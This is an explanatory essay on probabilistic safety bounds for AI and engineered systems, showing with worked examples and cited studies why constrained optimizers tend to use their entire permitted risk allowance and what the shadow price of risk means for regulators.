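# Why optimizers use up the risk that probabilistic safety bounds permit

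## What does a probabilistic safety bound promise?

A probabilistic safety bound requires that a system cause harm with no more than a stated probability. A regulator might license a chemical plant if its chance of a toxic release stays below one in ten thousand a year. A robotics team might let a drone fly if it collides on fewer than one flight in a thousand. Engineers have used such bounds for decades, and some AI researchers now propose that society use them to decide whether to accept powerful AI systems.

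People who build a system under a safety bound usually also want it to perform well, so they look for the best performer among the designs that meet the bound. Harm below the threshold carries no penalty in this search, while avoiding it usually takes money or reduces speed or output. The best performer therefore tends to be right at the threshold. How much this matters depends on exactly what the bound requires and what it leaves unspecified.

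### Policy, world model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general version of the proposal for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues object that current testing can find failures but cannot put a number on the failures it missed. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes that developers supply that number and an argument for it that outsiders can check.

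The argument has four parts. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the system's next action. A *world model* describes mathematically how those actions affect the surroundings. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution, because the modellers may not know the odds precisely. A *safety specification* formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, which one can usually read as the probability of harm or of its absence. A *verifier* computes or bounds this value. If the result falls in a permitted range, such as a harm probability of at most 0.01, the system counts as guaranteed safe.

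A system can satisfy a specification completely, unlike a reward function, which is the score a learning system ordinarily tries to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this to relieve optimisation pressure, because a system that has met its specification has no reason to push the world further in that direction. But the system also gets no credit for being safer than the specification requires.

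Whether an outcome counts as harm depends on a baseline, and one natural baseline is a system that does nothing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, runs a programme to build tools for probabilistic safety guarantees. The programme's first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives as an example a limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have come to no harm had the AI done nothing. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps this example. By this standard, the harm done by a hospital scheduling system includes harm to patients it endangers but excludes the deaths of patients who would have died anyway, even if a better scheduler could have saved them.

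The programme's aims changed between the two documents. The first thesis centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the consequences of another system's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. The hope was for a scientific and then an international consensus that powerful AI should run only inside such arrangements. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the programme meant to develop would probably arrive by default. ARIA stopped selecting a team for that work, and the second thesis moves its £18 million to mathematical tooling. The second thesis also describes a timely consensus on gatekeepers as less likely, and the new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Both theses use a bound on the probability of harm as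 their model of a specification.

### Two ways to write the limit

The older way of writing the limit is the *chance constraint*, which Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace to a paper of 1958. In their survey a decision-maker picks the cheapest option for which some condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the uncertain quantities turn out to be. An electricity operator, for instance, might buy the least reserve capacity that keeps the lights on with 99% probability. If the condition is the absence of harm, the problem becomes

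maximise performance, subject to P(harm) ≤ ε.

The second way comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward over a sequence of steps. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), each step yields a cost as well as a reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the most popular formulations in the field:

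maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all possible outcomes, the limit d is fixed in advance, and both totals may give less weight to later steps. The quantity on the right of either inequality, ε or d, is the *risk budget* or allowance. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative limit with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The word "budget" suits a battery, since arriving with almost no charge left does no damage. If the limit is on injuries instead, the arithmetic is the same, but using up the allowance means that people get hurt.

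*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two limits are not interchangeable. Many requirements in robotics concern the probability of any collision during an episode, which is different from the average accumulated cost. For example, if one drone strays into a forbidden zone on one flight in 100 and stays there for 50 time steps, while another strays on every second flight but leaves after one step, both average half an unsafe step per flight. Both therefore meet a cost limit of 0.5, but only the first meets a chance constraint with ε = 1%, because the second strays fifty times as often.

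Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 also keeps the probability of at least one unsafe step below 1%, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. The reverse doesn't hold. Wachi and colleagues describe researchers limiting the expected number instead of the probability, because chance constraints over a whole sequence of steps are hard to solve directly. This substitute is stricter than necessary whenever unsafe steps come in clusters, as they do for the first drone. The two limits are the same if the first harm ends the episode and later steps count as much as earlier ones, because the number of harms is then either zero or one.

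### Per step, per run, per year

A bound on the probability of harm must also specify whether it applies to each action or to a whole episode. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it and blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. They calculate that if every action in a 25-step episode carries a 10% chance of harm, which a per-action threshold of 0.1 would allow, the chance of harm somewhere in the episode is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

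They also tested this with a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs. Any payoff above a fixed level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The experimenters gave one version of the guardrail the true harm probabilities. This version brought deaths close to zero at low thresholds, but at a threshold of 0.1 its death rate was high, even though every action it allowed had met the bound.

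Conversely, one can divide a limit on the whole episode into limits per step. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Holding each of 25 steps to 0.04% therefore keeps the episode within 1%, whether or not the steps are independent. Geng and Xie describe the same method for splitting one joint constraint into many individual ones, and warn that a good split is usually hard to find. An even split also rules out some policies that the original bound allows, such as one that takes the whole 1% risk on a single dangerous shortcut and no risk anywhere else.

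The same arithmetic applies to years. A plant with a 1% chance of an accident each year, independently, has a 26% chance of at least one accident in thirty years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a finite period and requiring a new verification before it may continue. This makes verification easier because it has to cover only a short period. But unless somebody keeps a running total of the risk, each renewal permits the full amount again.

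None of these choices of unit accounts for the size of the harm. A chance constraint treats a bruise and a death the same if both meet the definition of harm. Geng and Xie note that a single chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on *value at risk*, the loss that is exceeded only with a stated probability, and this number stays the same however bad the losses beyond it become. A cost limit can assign higher costs to worse outcomes, but it then constrains only the average cost. Regulators who care about size can use a societal risk curve, which is in effect a family of bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues describe it as setting a permitted yearly frequency for each magnitude of accident.

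### Why the threshold is rarely zero

Researchers sometimes require that a system cause no harm at all. Wachi and colleagues list three formulations in which the system must respect its limits with probability one, for applications that include planetary exploration and medical treatment. In many settings, though, no policy can meet that requirement, except perhaps one that keeps the system from operating.

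One reason is mathematical. Geng and Xie show that when the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution, a simple chance constraint becomes an ordinary constraint with a safety margin whose width depends on ε. The margin is about 2.3 standard deviations for a 1% risk and about 4.8 for a one-in-a-million risk. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no finite reserve of generating capacity could eliminate the risk. If a modeller cuts the tails off the distribution, a finite margin does bring the computed risk to zero, but that result depends on where the modeller made the cut. Dalrymple and colleagues attach the same qualification to formal proofs, which can establish a failure probability of zero only relative to the world model.

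Too much caution can also make a system useless. One guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested uses a set of plausible theories about the world and evaluates each action by the theory that predicts the most harm. When they widened the set far enough, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned almost no reward. Older technologies have not eliminated failure either. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

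Mathematics alone does not determine ε, so somebody has to choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues would like the criteria for that choice to come from collective deliberation. Ammann treats the acceptable level of risk as something for the people it affects to decide, and lists an open problem: how to combine their preferences when information about them is incomplete.

### A thousand scenarios

In an invented example, an AI system runs an industrial plant. If the plant stood idle, nobody would be harmed, so any harm is an increase over the do-nothing baseline. Each year, exactly one of 1,000 equally likely scenarios occurs, such as a jammed valve, a flood or a mislabelled delivery. The system decides in advance which scenarios to guard against, and every guard works perfectly. Guarding against scenario number *i* costs *i* units. If scenario *i* occurs without a guard, it causes *i*²/1000 units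 of harm.

| Scenario | Cost of guarding | Harm if it strikes unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A scenario that costs ten times as much to guard against does a hundred times as much harm. Costs and harms are measured in different units, such as pounds and injuries, and the bound doesn't include a rate for converting between them. To keep the example simple, the owners can eliminate all risk by guarding against every scenario, which costs 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 units, but they would prefer to pay less.

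The specification allows a 1% chance of harm per year. Each unguarded scenario adds 0.1%, so the system may leave up to ten unguarded. The policy is the list of scenarios the system guards against, and the world model is the table extended to all 1,000 rows, plus the assumption that all the scenarios are equally likely. The verifier only needs to count the unguarded scenarios and divide by 1,000. Since at most one scenario occurs in a year, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of harmful events would be equivalent.

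A plant certified to meet this bound may have ten unguarded scenarios, or three, or none. Geng and Xie note that a solution whose risk falls far below ε is usually called "conservative", and the same definition covers solutions that cost far more than the best one available. Unused risk allowance therefore looks like a shortcoming to a specialist in optimisation.

The certificate also doesn't specify which scenarios are unguarded. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten scenarios out of a thousand, and leaving any such set unguarded gives a harm probability of exactly 1%. The set could be the ten mildest scenarios, which do at most a tenth of a unit of harm, or the ten worst, which do at least 982 units each.

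The 1% figure comes from the world model. If the true probabilities of the ten unguarded scenarios are twice those in the model, the yearly risk is 2%, and the verifier cannot detect the error because it uses the same table.

A certificate for one plant also gives no information about the plant next door. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard safety engineering calculation in which two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/*n* both fail with probability at most 1/*n*², provided that the failures are independent. But fifty plants running the same policy leave the same ten scenarios unguarded. If a single flood or bad software update can reach all fifty, they can all fail in the same year, even if each plant's 1% certificate is correct.

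## Why does an optimal policy use the whole allowance?

The best policy that meets a safety bound takes as much risk as the bound allows when more risk improves performance, the objective rewards only performance, and policies near that limit are available.

Reducing risk sometimes improves performance. Replacing a corroded valve, for example, prevents leaks and avoids downtime, so the plant becomes safer and more profitable. An optimizer makes every change of this kind because it improves performance. After that, any further gain in safety requires giving up some performance. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) call the set of policies with this trade-off the Pareto front.

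The chance constraint and the CMDP both leave harm out of the objective, so only the bound limits the risk. Real owners may have their own reasons to avoid harm. Suppose the owners of the thousand-scenario plant expected to pay 995,500 units in damages whenever an unguarded scenario occurred. Each unguarded scenario would then cost them an average of 995.5 units a year, and they would pay for every guard cheaper than that. Only scenarios 996 to 1,000 would remain unguarded, at a total risk of 0.5%, so the 1% bound would not affect their choice.

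Randomising between policies provides the intermediate risk levels that real options often lack. This addresses what looks like the weakest part of the argument, its need for policies near the threshold.

### The exchange argument

Suppose policy A is the best policy that meets the bound, and its harm probability *a* is below the threshold ε. Suppose also that some policy B performs better. Then B's harm probability *b* must be above ε, since otherwise B would also meet the bound and A would not be the best.

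Now let the system toss a weighted coin before it starts, and run B with probability *p* and A otherwise. This mixture's harm probability is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. Setting *p* = (ε − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) makes this exactly ε, so the mixture meets the bound. Its expected performance is a weighted average of A's and B's, which is higher than A's, so A was not the best policy that meets the bound.

For example, A might produce 100 units with a 0.4% risk, while B might produce 120 units with a 2.4% risk. Under a 1% bound, the system can run B with probability 0.3 and A otherwise. It then produces 106 units on average, at a risk of exactly 1%.

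The best policy within the bound can therefore leave part of the allowance unused only if no policy outside the bound performs better. The proof requires only that the system can choose between policies at random, and that performance and risk both average over that choice, as expected rewards and probabilities do.

Optimization theory expresses the same result with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a weight of zero or more on violations of the bound. The optimizer then maximises

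performance − λ · (P(harm) − ε).

At the optimum, provided that mixtures are available and at least one policy has risk to spare, the multiplier satisfies *complementary slackness*:

λ · (ε − P(harm)) = 0.

The term in brackets is the slack, or unused allowance. Since the product is zero, at least one factor must be zero. If λ is zero, the optimizer would choose the same policy without the bound. If λ is positive, the slack is zero and the policy uses the whole allowance. The size of λ depends on how much performance a little more risk would bring.

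*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) covers the case where the multiplier λ is zero, in a CMDP that limits how often sensors transmit rather than harm. If the best schedule without the limit already transmits no more often than the limit allows, λ is zero and that schedule is optimal. Otherwise, the optimum may be a mixture of two schedules.

### The plant with a thousand scenarios

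In the thousand-scenario example, the 1% bound lets the system leave ten scenarios unguarded. A plan that leaves only nine unguarded cannot be optimal, because dropping one more guard saves at least one unit and still meets the bound. The optimal plan therefore drops exactly ten guards, the most expensive ones, which cover scenarios 991 to 1,000. This saves 9,955 of the 500,500 units that full protection costs, or about 2%, and the plant's risk is exactly 1%.

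If the regulator raises the allowance to 1.05%, no fixed list of guards can use all of it. Leaving eleven scenarios unguarded would give a risk of 1.1%, so a fixed list has to stay at 1% and leave the other 0.05 percentage points unused. But the system could toss a fair coin at the start of each year and drop the guard for scenario 990 if the coin lands heads. Its risk would then be 1.05%, halfway between 1% and 1.1%, and it would save another 495 units a year on average.

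Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a policy allows randomising, but the mixture meets the bound only before the coin is tossed. In half of all years, an inspector who arrives after the toss finds a plant with a 1.1% risk. A specification that applies to each year's actual list of guards would rule out the coin toss and leave the 0.05 percentage points unused. If the bound applied to the average across a fleet, an owner of fifty plants could still reach 1.05% without randomising, by guarding against scenario 990 at half of them.

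### Why two policies are enough

A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Under standard technical conditions, a CMDP with one constraint has an optimal policy that mixes at most two deterministic ones.

Schmid and colleagues give a geometric argument. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with its expected cost on one axis and its safety on the other. A mixture of several policies lies at a weighted average of their points, so the mixtures fill the area that a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose. Among the mixtures that are safe enough, the one with the lowest expected cost lies on the boundary of this area. Each straight piece of the boundary joins two of the original points, so mixing those two policies is enough.

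*Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) outlines a proof that also explains why the mixture uses the whole allowance. It describes a policy by its occupation measure, the long-run fraction of time spent in each state taking each action. The possible occupation measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Average reward and average cost are both linear on this solid, so without a cost limit one of its corners is optimal. A cost limit cuts the solid with a plane, which creates a new corner wherever it crosses an edge. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of that edge, and its cost equals the limit exactly because it lies on the plane. The optimum is again at a corner. If it is an old corner whose cost is below the limit, the same policy would have been optimal without the limit.

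The two policies need to differ in only one state, according to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), which credits the result to Feinberg and Rothblum. The plant's two plans fit this pattern, since they differ only in whether they guard against scenario 990.

With more constraints, an optimal policy may need to randomise more. In 1989, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* showed that a policy with *K* limits on average cost never needs to randomise in more than *K* states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for problems with infinitely many states where later rewards count for less. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the count by including only the constraints that bind at the optimum. A plant with separate limits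 on toxic releases, fires and power cuts might have to mix four policies under the older count, but only two under the newer one if only the fire limit binds.

### Choosing the mixture

Schmid and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm. They minimise expected cost over a fixed number of steps while requiring that the system stay safe throughout with probability at least α, which corresponds to 1 − ε. Standard methods work backwards from the last step and use only the current state. This problem also depends on the past, because a system that has already left the safe region cannot fail a second time. Schmid and colleagues therefore add one bit to the state to record whether the system has been safe so far.

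For any fixed λ, the standard method finds a deterministic policy that minimises expected cost minus λ times the probability of staying safe. When λ is zero, this policy has the lowest possible expected cost. Raising λ never reduces the policy's safety or its expected cost, but the probability of staying safe may jump from below α to above it without ever equalling it. The algorithm narrows in on this jump by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of λ. It ends with one policy that is not quite safe enough and another that is safer than necessary but has a higher expected cost.

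The algorithm then mixes the two. It runs the safer policy with probability

*p* = (α − V_low) / (V_high − V_low),

where V_low and V_high are the two policies' probabilities of staying safe. For instance, if α is 90% and the policies are 88% and 94% safe, *p* is one third and the mixture is exactly 90% safe. A larger *p* would also meet the requirement. Schmid and colleagues reject it because they want to run the cheaper policy as often as the constraint permits.

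One example is a fishery. The policy should catch as many fish as possible over 100 periods while keeping at least a 75% chance that the stock never falls below 13 units, a level from which it almost never recovers. The best policy found catches about 130 units on average, with a 25% chance of collapse, the most the constraint allows.

### Planners whose failure rates track the budget

Robot simulations show the same pattern across a range of thresholds. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli, 2013) studies a robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles while random noise pushes it off course. The robot can take a short route through narrow corridors or a safer detour around the obstacles. Without a limit on risk, the robot took a corridor and collided in about 49% of runs. A policy that only minimised collisions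 took the detour and had none in 2,000 runs.

Huynh and colleagues then set different limits on the probability of collision and simulated 5,000 runs for each. Lower costs are better, and they are negative because reaching the goal earns a large bonus.

| Permitted collision probability | Simulated collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 40% | −115.49 |
| 30% | 28.19% | −76.80 |
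| 20% | 15.60% | −65.81 |
| 10% | 10.24% | −58.00 |
| 5% | 4.20% | −42.53 |
| 1% | 0.84% | −19.42 |
| 0.1% | 0.00% | −18.86 |

The collision rate follows the limit down from 40% to 1%, and the cost rises at every step. At the 20% limit, the robot left some of its allowance unused, by more than the half a percentage point or so that chance would explain. The algorithm approaches the optimum only as it draws more samples, and Huynh and colleagues tested it after 4,000 iterations, so it may not have reached the optimum.

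Huynh and colleagues' method treats the remaining allowance as a quantity that changes during the run. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent with an allowance of 0.6 takes an action that has a 50% chance of destroying it. If it survives, its remaining allowance is 0.2, because ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.6. In Huynh and colleagues' version, the allowance can also grow when the robot gets lucky. Once the allowance is at least as large as the risk of following the unconstrained policy from the robot's current position, the robot switches to that policy.

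Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, tested a simulated warehouse robot that can drive through a zone where people pick goods or go around it. Contact with a moving obstacle ends the trip. The contact rate was 0.307 without a risk budget, 0.268 with a budget of 0.30, and 0.011 with a budget of 0.02. Over the same range, the average cost of a trip rose from 22.41 to 33.99.

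The robot's learning rule moves the contact rate towards the budget from below as well as from above. The program keeps a multiplier that makes risky routes look longer. With a budget of 0.10, it raises the multiplier by 0.9 of a step after each trip with a contact and lowers it by 0.1 of a step after each trip without one. These changes balance only when one trip in ten has a contact. If the robot has fewer contacts than that, the multiplier drifts down and the robot takes more risk. This feedback continues until contacts reach the budget or the multiplier reaches zero, a condition called complementary slackness.

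Arief and colleagues warn that the robot meets the budget only on average across maps. At intermediate budgets the multiplier oscillates, and the contact rate on an individual map can exceed the budget.

Both experiments calculate or simulate risk using the designers' own description of the environment, so they support the claim about optimization but do not test whether a robot in a real warehouse would have the same number of accidents.

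### When part of the allowance stays unused

Sometimes the best policy without a bound is already safe enough. Huynh and colleagues' robot would behave the same way under any limit above about 49%. In one of Brázdil and colleagues' mazes, a planner with no risk limit destroyed its robot in only 0.5% of runs, so an allowance of 10% did not constrain it. Schmid and colleagues call such problems trivial and check for them first, but they report that the lowest-cost policy is usually not safe enough. Even in a trivial problem, several policies may tie for the lowest cost, and an optimizer that gives safety no weight may return the riskiest of them. Schmid and colleagues suggest a very small positive λ, which favours the safer policies while barely raising the cost.

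When the options are discrete, a system that cannot randomise also leaves some of its allowance unused. In the warehouse, no single route had a contact rate near 0.15. At intermediate budgets, a robot restricted to one deterministic policy had to take a much longer and safer route, at a cost of 29.35. Arief and colleagues' program reduced the cost to 25.49 by alternating between two routes across trips. How much allowance goes unused depends on how coarse the options are. A plant with a thousand equally likely scenarios leaves less than 0.1 percentage points unused. With only ten, each unguarded scenario would add 10 percentage points of risk, so the plant could not use a 1% allowance without randomising. Schmid and colleagues point out that a single deterministic policy can meet the required level exactly if the trade-off between cost and safety is a smooth curve with no straight segments.

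Conservative approximations of the risk also leave slack. Many planners rely on Boole's inequality and limit the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, which overstates the risk when unsafe steps come in clusters. The optimizer still uses up its allowance as measured by the sum, but the true risk is lower. Schmid and colleagues compared this approach with their exact method in a navigation task. With a required safety of 60%, the planner that used Boole's inequality found a policy with a cost of 5,822, while the exact method found one with a cost of 4,122. At 10%, the costs were 4,113 and 1,522. In the fishery, the approximation made the requirement look impossible to meet.

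The gap closes if complete safety is attainable and the required level approaches 100%. Otherwise, an optimizer can use up part of this safety margin by changing how it fails. Schmid and colleagues observed that the policy based on Boole's inequality left the forbidden area as fast as possible after entering it, which lowers the sum without preventing the violation. Researchers generally treat the remaining margin as a defect, and Huynh and colleagues criticise earlier planners as over-conservative for this reason. A developer who relies on the margin for safety may therefore lose it when a better algorithm comes out.

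Finally, a weak search may miss the optimal policy and choose one whose risk is below or above the allowance. Brázdil and colleagues' planner came close to its limit in one small maze, with a failure rate of 9.4% against an allowance of 10%. In a gambling task with 200 wealth levels, its failure rate was only 0.7% against an allowance of 5%. In their largest maze, it earned an average of 1,311 with a 10% allowance but only 1,276 with no limit. Removing a limit cannot make the best available policy worse, so the search must have missed better policies. In the maze where nearly safe policies were available, an older planner that they ran for comparison destroyed the robot in 65% of runs under a 10% limit, because it could not find a good plan in the time it had.

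## What is a little more permitted risk worth?

An optimizer usually uses all the risk it is permitted, whether the last bit improves its performance a lot or hardly at all. The *shadow price* of risk measures that improvement. If V(ε) is the best performance attainable under the bound P(harm) ≤ ε, the shadow price is the slope of V at the current threshold, which is the extra performance per unit of added risk when ε increases slightly. It is never negative, because raising ε doesn't remove any options.

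### Why the multiplier is the price

The multiplier λ usually equals this slope. Suppose that mixtures of policies are available, as in the exchange argument. The best policy under ε then also maximises performance − λ · (P(harm) − ε), and by complementary slackness this maximum is V(ε). Now change the threshold to ε′. The best policy under ε′ performs at V(ε′) and has some harm probability P′. It cannot exceed the maximum, so

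V(ε′) − λ · (P′ − ε) ≤ V(ε).

Since P′ is at most ε′, it follows that

V(ε′) ≤ V(ε) + λ · (ε′ − ε).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that touches the curve V at ε and never falls below the curve. If V is smooth at ε, only the tangent line does this, so λ is the slope of V at ε. If V has a kink at ε, several lines do, and λ can be anything between the slopes of V just to the right and just to the left of ε.

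The thousand-scenario plant's cost curve has a kink at every multiple of 0.1%. At a threshold of 1%, permitting another 0.1 percentage point of risk would save 990 units, because an eleventh scenario could be left unguarded. Tightening the threshold to 0.9% would cost 991 units, because the system would have to guard against scenario 991 again. λ is therefore between 990 and 991 units per 0.1 percentage point, or 990,000 to 991,000 units per expected harmful event.

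This number also works as a fine. If the regulator replaced the bound with a charge of 990,500 units for every harmful event, the owners would drop the same ten guards.

### When the options are lumpy

The slope and the multiplier can differ if the system has few options and cannot randomise. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two paths. Path A costs 20 and fails with probability 0.5%, while path B costs 10 and fails with probability 1.5%. Under a 1% limit, a planner that must pick one path picks A. Raising the limit to 1.4% does not change the cost, so the slope is zero, but raising it to 1.5% halves the cost.

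If the planner may choose between the paths by tossing a fair coin, it meets the 1% limit at an average cost of 15. Each further 0.1 percentage point of permitted risk then lowers the average cost by one unit. On a graph of cost against risk, the mixtures of A and B form a straight line, and λ is its steepness. Standard methods for calculating λ give the same value whether or not the planner may randomise. If it may not, λ describes savings that it cannot make in small steps.

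Ono and colleagues proved that the saving from randomising equals the *duality gap*, the difference between the cost of the best single policy and the lower bound from the multiplier method. In the example, the gap is 20 − 15 = 5.

In practice, randomising between policies often gains little. In a simulated Mars landing with a 0.1% limit on the probability of failure, the best single policy had a 0.016% probability of failure, leaving most of the permitted risk unused. The next useful policy shortened the rover's expected drive by 0.7% but had a 0.574% probability of failure. Choosing randomly between the two, with an overall failure probability of exactly 0.1%, shortened the expected drive by only about 0.1%. In 200 path-planning problems with randomly placed obstacles, randomising improved the solution in 37, often only marginally.

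### Sharing out a risk budget

A planner with one risk limit for a whole journey must also decide where to take the risk. Boole's inequality lets it divide the limit among the time steps, but an even split is usually wasteful. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates this with a racing driver who wants to keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but saves no time on a straight. A good driver therefore leaves a wide margin on the straights and takes most of the risk at the corner.

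Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, divide a budget among several vehicles by putting a price on risk. In their example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire, and the mission fails if either is lost. Both work better at low altitude, where the risk is higher, but the tanker gains more from flying low. A program announces a price *p*, and each vehicle's planner chooses the risk δ that minimises

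J(δ) + p · δ,

where J(δ) is the vehicle's lowest cost when it may take risk δ. If the chosen risks add up to more than the budget, the program raises the price. If they add up to less, it lowers the price.

At the final price *p*, the last bit of risk that each risk-taking vehicle accepts lowers its cost by *p* per unit of risk. Otherwise, moving some risk from a vehicle that gains less from it to one that gains more would cut the total cost. The final price is the multiplier λ for the whole mission.

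*Iterative risk allocation*, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, reaches a better split without announcing prices. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, apply it as follows:

1. Divide the budget evenly among all constraints and time steps.
2. Find the cheapest plan that meets these individual limits, and calculate the risk that the plan actually takes at each one.
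3. Where the plan takes less risk than its limit allows, the constraint is *inactive*. Lower that limit part of the way towards the actual risk. The same plan still meets it, so the cost doesn't change.
4. Share the freed risk equally among the *active* constraints, where the plan uses the whole limit. Looser limits there usually reduce the cost and never raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cost stops falling.

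The method needs a first plan that meets every individual limit. In *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) had to find such a plan for a robot arm, so their version gives the freed risk to the constraints that the current plan violates.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tested their version on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another while staying inside its line of sight. They allowed at most a 3% chance of leaving this region at any point in the manoeuvre. With an even split, the true risk was 1.23%. With iterative allocation it was 2.998%, and the objective function fell only slightly. They count this as an improvement because the even split was overly conservative and the new plan is much closer to the design limit.

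The result also shows that an optimizer may take a risk for little gain. The planner took more than twice the risk that a 1.23% limit would have allowed. An optimal plan under that limit would have done at least as well on the planner's objective as the evenly split plan, so the added risk between 1.23% and 3% must have brought little improvement per unit, on average.

### How the price changes as the threshold tightens

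In the plant, the price of risk never exceeds 1,000 units per 0.1 percentage point, even as the threshold approaches zero, because full protection has a finite cost. Many real problems have no such ceiling. In *Optimization Under Rare Events*, Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024) study a decision-maker who chooses how much of several risky activities to undertake. More activity brings more profit but also a higher chance that losses exceed a fixed limit. The best attainable profit shrinks towards zero as the permitted chance ε does.

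How fast it shrinks depends on how likely extreme losses are. Under *light tails*, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, very large losses are extremely rare. Under *heavy tails*, the probability of a loss larger than *x* falls only as a power of *x*, roughly as 1/*x*^α. Leaving out slowly varying factors, the best profit for small ε is

light tails: V(ε) ≈ C / (log 1/ε)^(1/β)

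heavy tails: V(ε) ≈ C · ε^(1/α)

Here C is a constant that differs between problems, and β is 2 for normal losses and 1 for exponential ones. By these formulas, tightening the threshold from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces profit by about 29% if losses are normal, by half if they are exponential, and by about 97% if they follow a power law with α = 2.

In both cases the slope of V grows without limit as ε approaches zero. An extra one-in-a-million chance of harm barely changes an allowance of 1%, but it doubles an allowance of one in a million.

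Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study the opposite case, in which a supplier must add capacity to become more reliable. They ask how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to halve the chance of a shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. In the simplest case, with one customer area and normally distributed demand, the reserve above average demand grows about 6%, from 3.09 to 3.29 standard deviations. If demand follows a power law with α = 2, total capacity must grow by 41%. For a broad class of such problems, they prove that how fast costs grow depends on the tails of the individual demands, while the way demands move together changes costs only by a constant factor.

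Tails also determine how much profit is lost by replacing the chance constraint with a common substitute, a stricter limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. Blanchet and colleagues show that under light tails, the best profit under the CVaR limit approaches the best profit under the chance constraint as ε shrinks. Under a power law, the CVaR limit achieves only a fraction 1 − 1/α of that profit, which is half when α = 2. More profit is lost under heavy tails because losses that exceed the limit tend to overshoot it by an amount comparable to the limit itself, while light-tailed losses usually exceed it by only a small fraction.

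### Pressure on the threshold

The shadow price also measures how much someone gains by weakening a bound. For the plant's owners, an extra 0.1 percentage point of risk is worth 990 units a year, whether they get it because the regulator raises the threshold, a consultant's world model leaves out a scenario, or a lawyer persuades the regulator that one kind of accident doesn't count as harm. A regulator with few inspectors could therefore check the certificates with the highest shadow price first.

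The price is accurate only for small changes. Doubling the plant's allowance to 2% would save 9,855 units, slightly less than ten times 990, because dropping each additional guard saves less than dropping the last. Discrete options cause larger errors. The planner that must choose between paths A and B gains nothing from a limit of 1.1%, so its local price is zero, but its owner would gain ten units by getting the limit raised to 1.5%. To detect such pressure to raise the limit, a regulator needs the curve V over a range of thresholds.

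### Does a high price mean that the threshold is too strict?

The multiplier λ, the performance gained per unit of extra permitted risk, can also help a regulator choose the threshold. Suppose society would give up W units of performance to avoid one harmful event. It would then want the policy that maximises performance − W · P(harm), which is the optimizer's combined objective with W in place of λ, apart from a constant. The threshold is too loose if λ is below W, because a further cut in risk would sacrifice less performance than society is willing to give up for it, and too strict if λ is above W.

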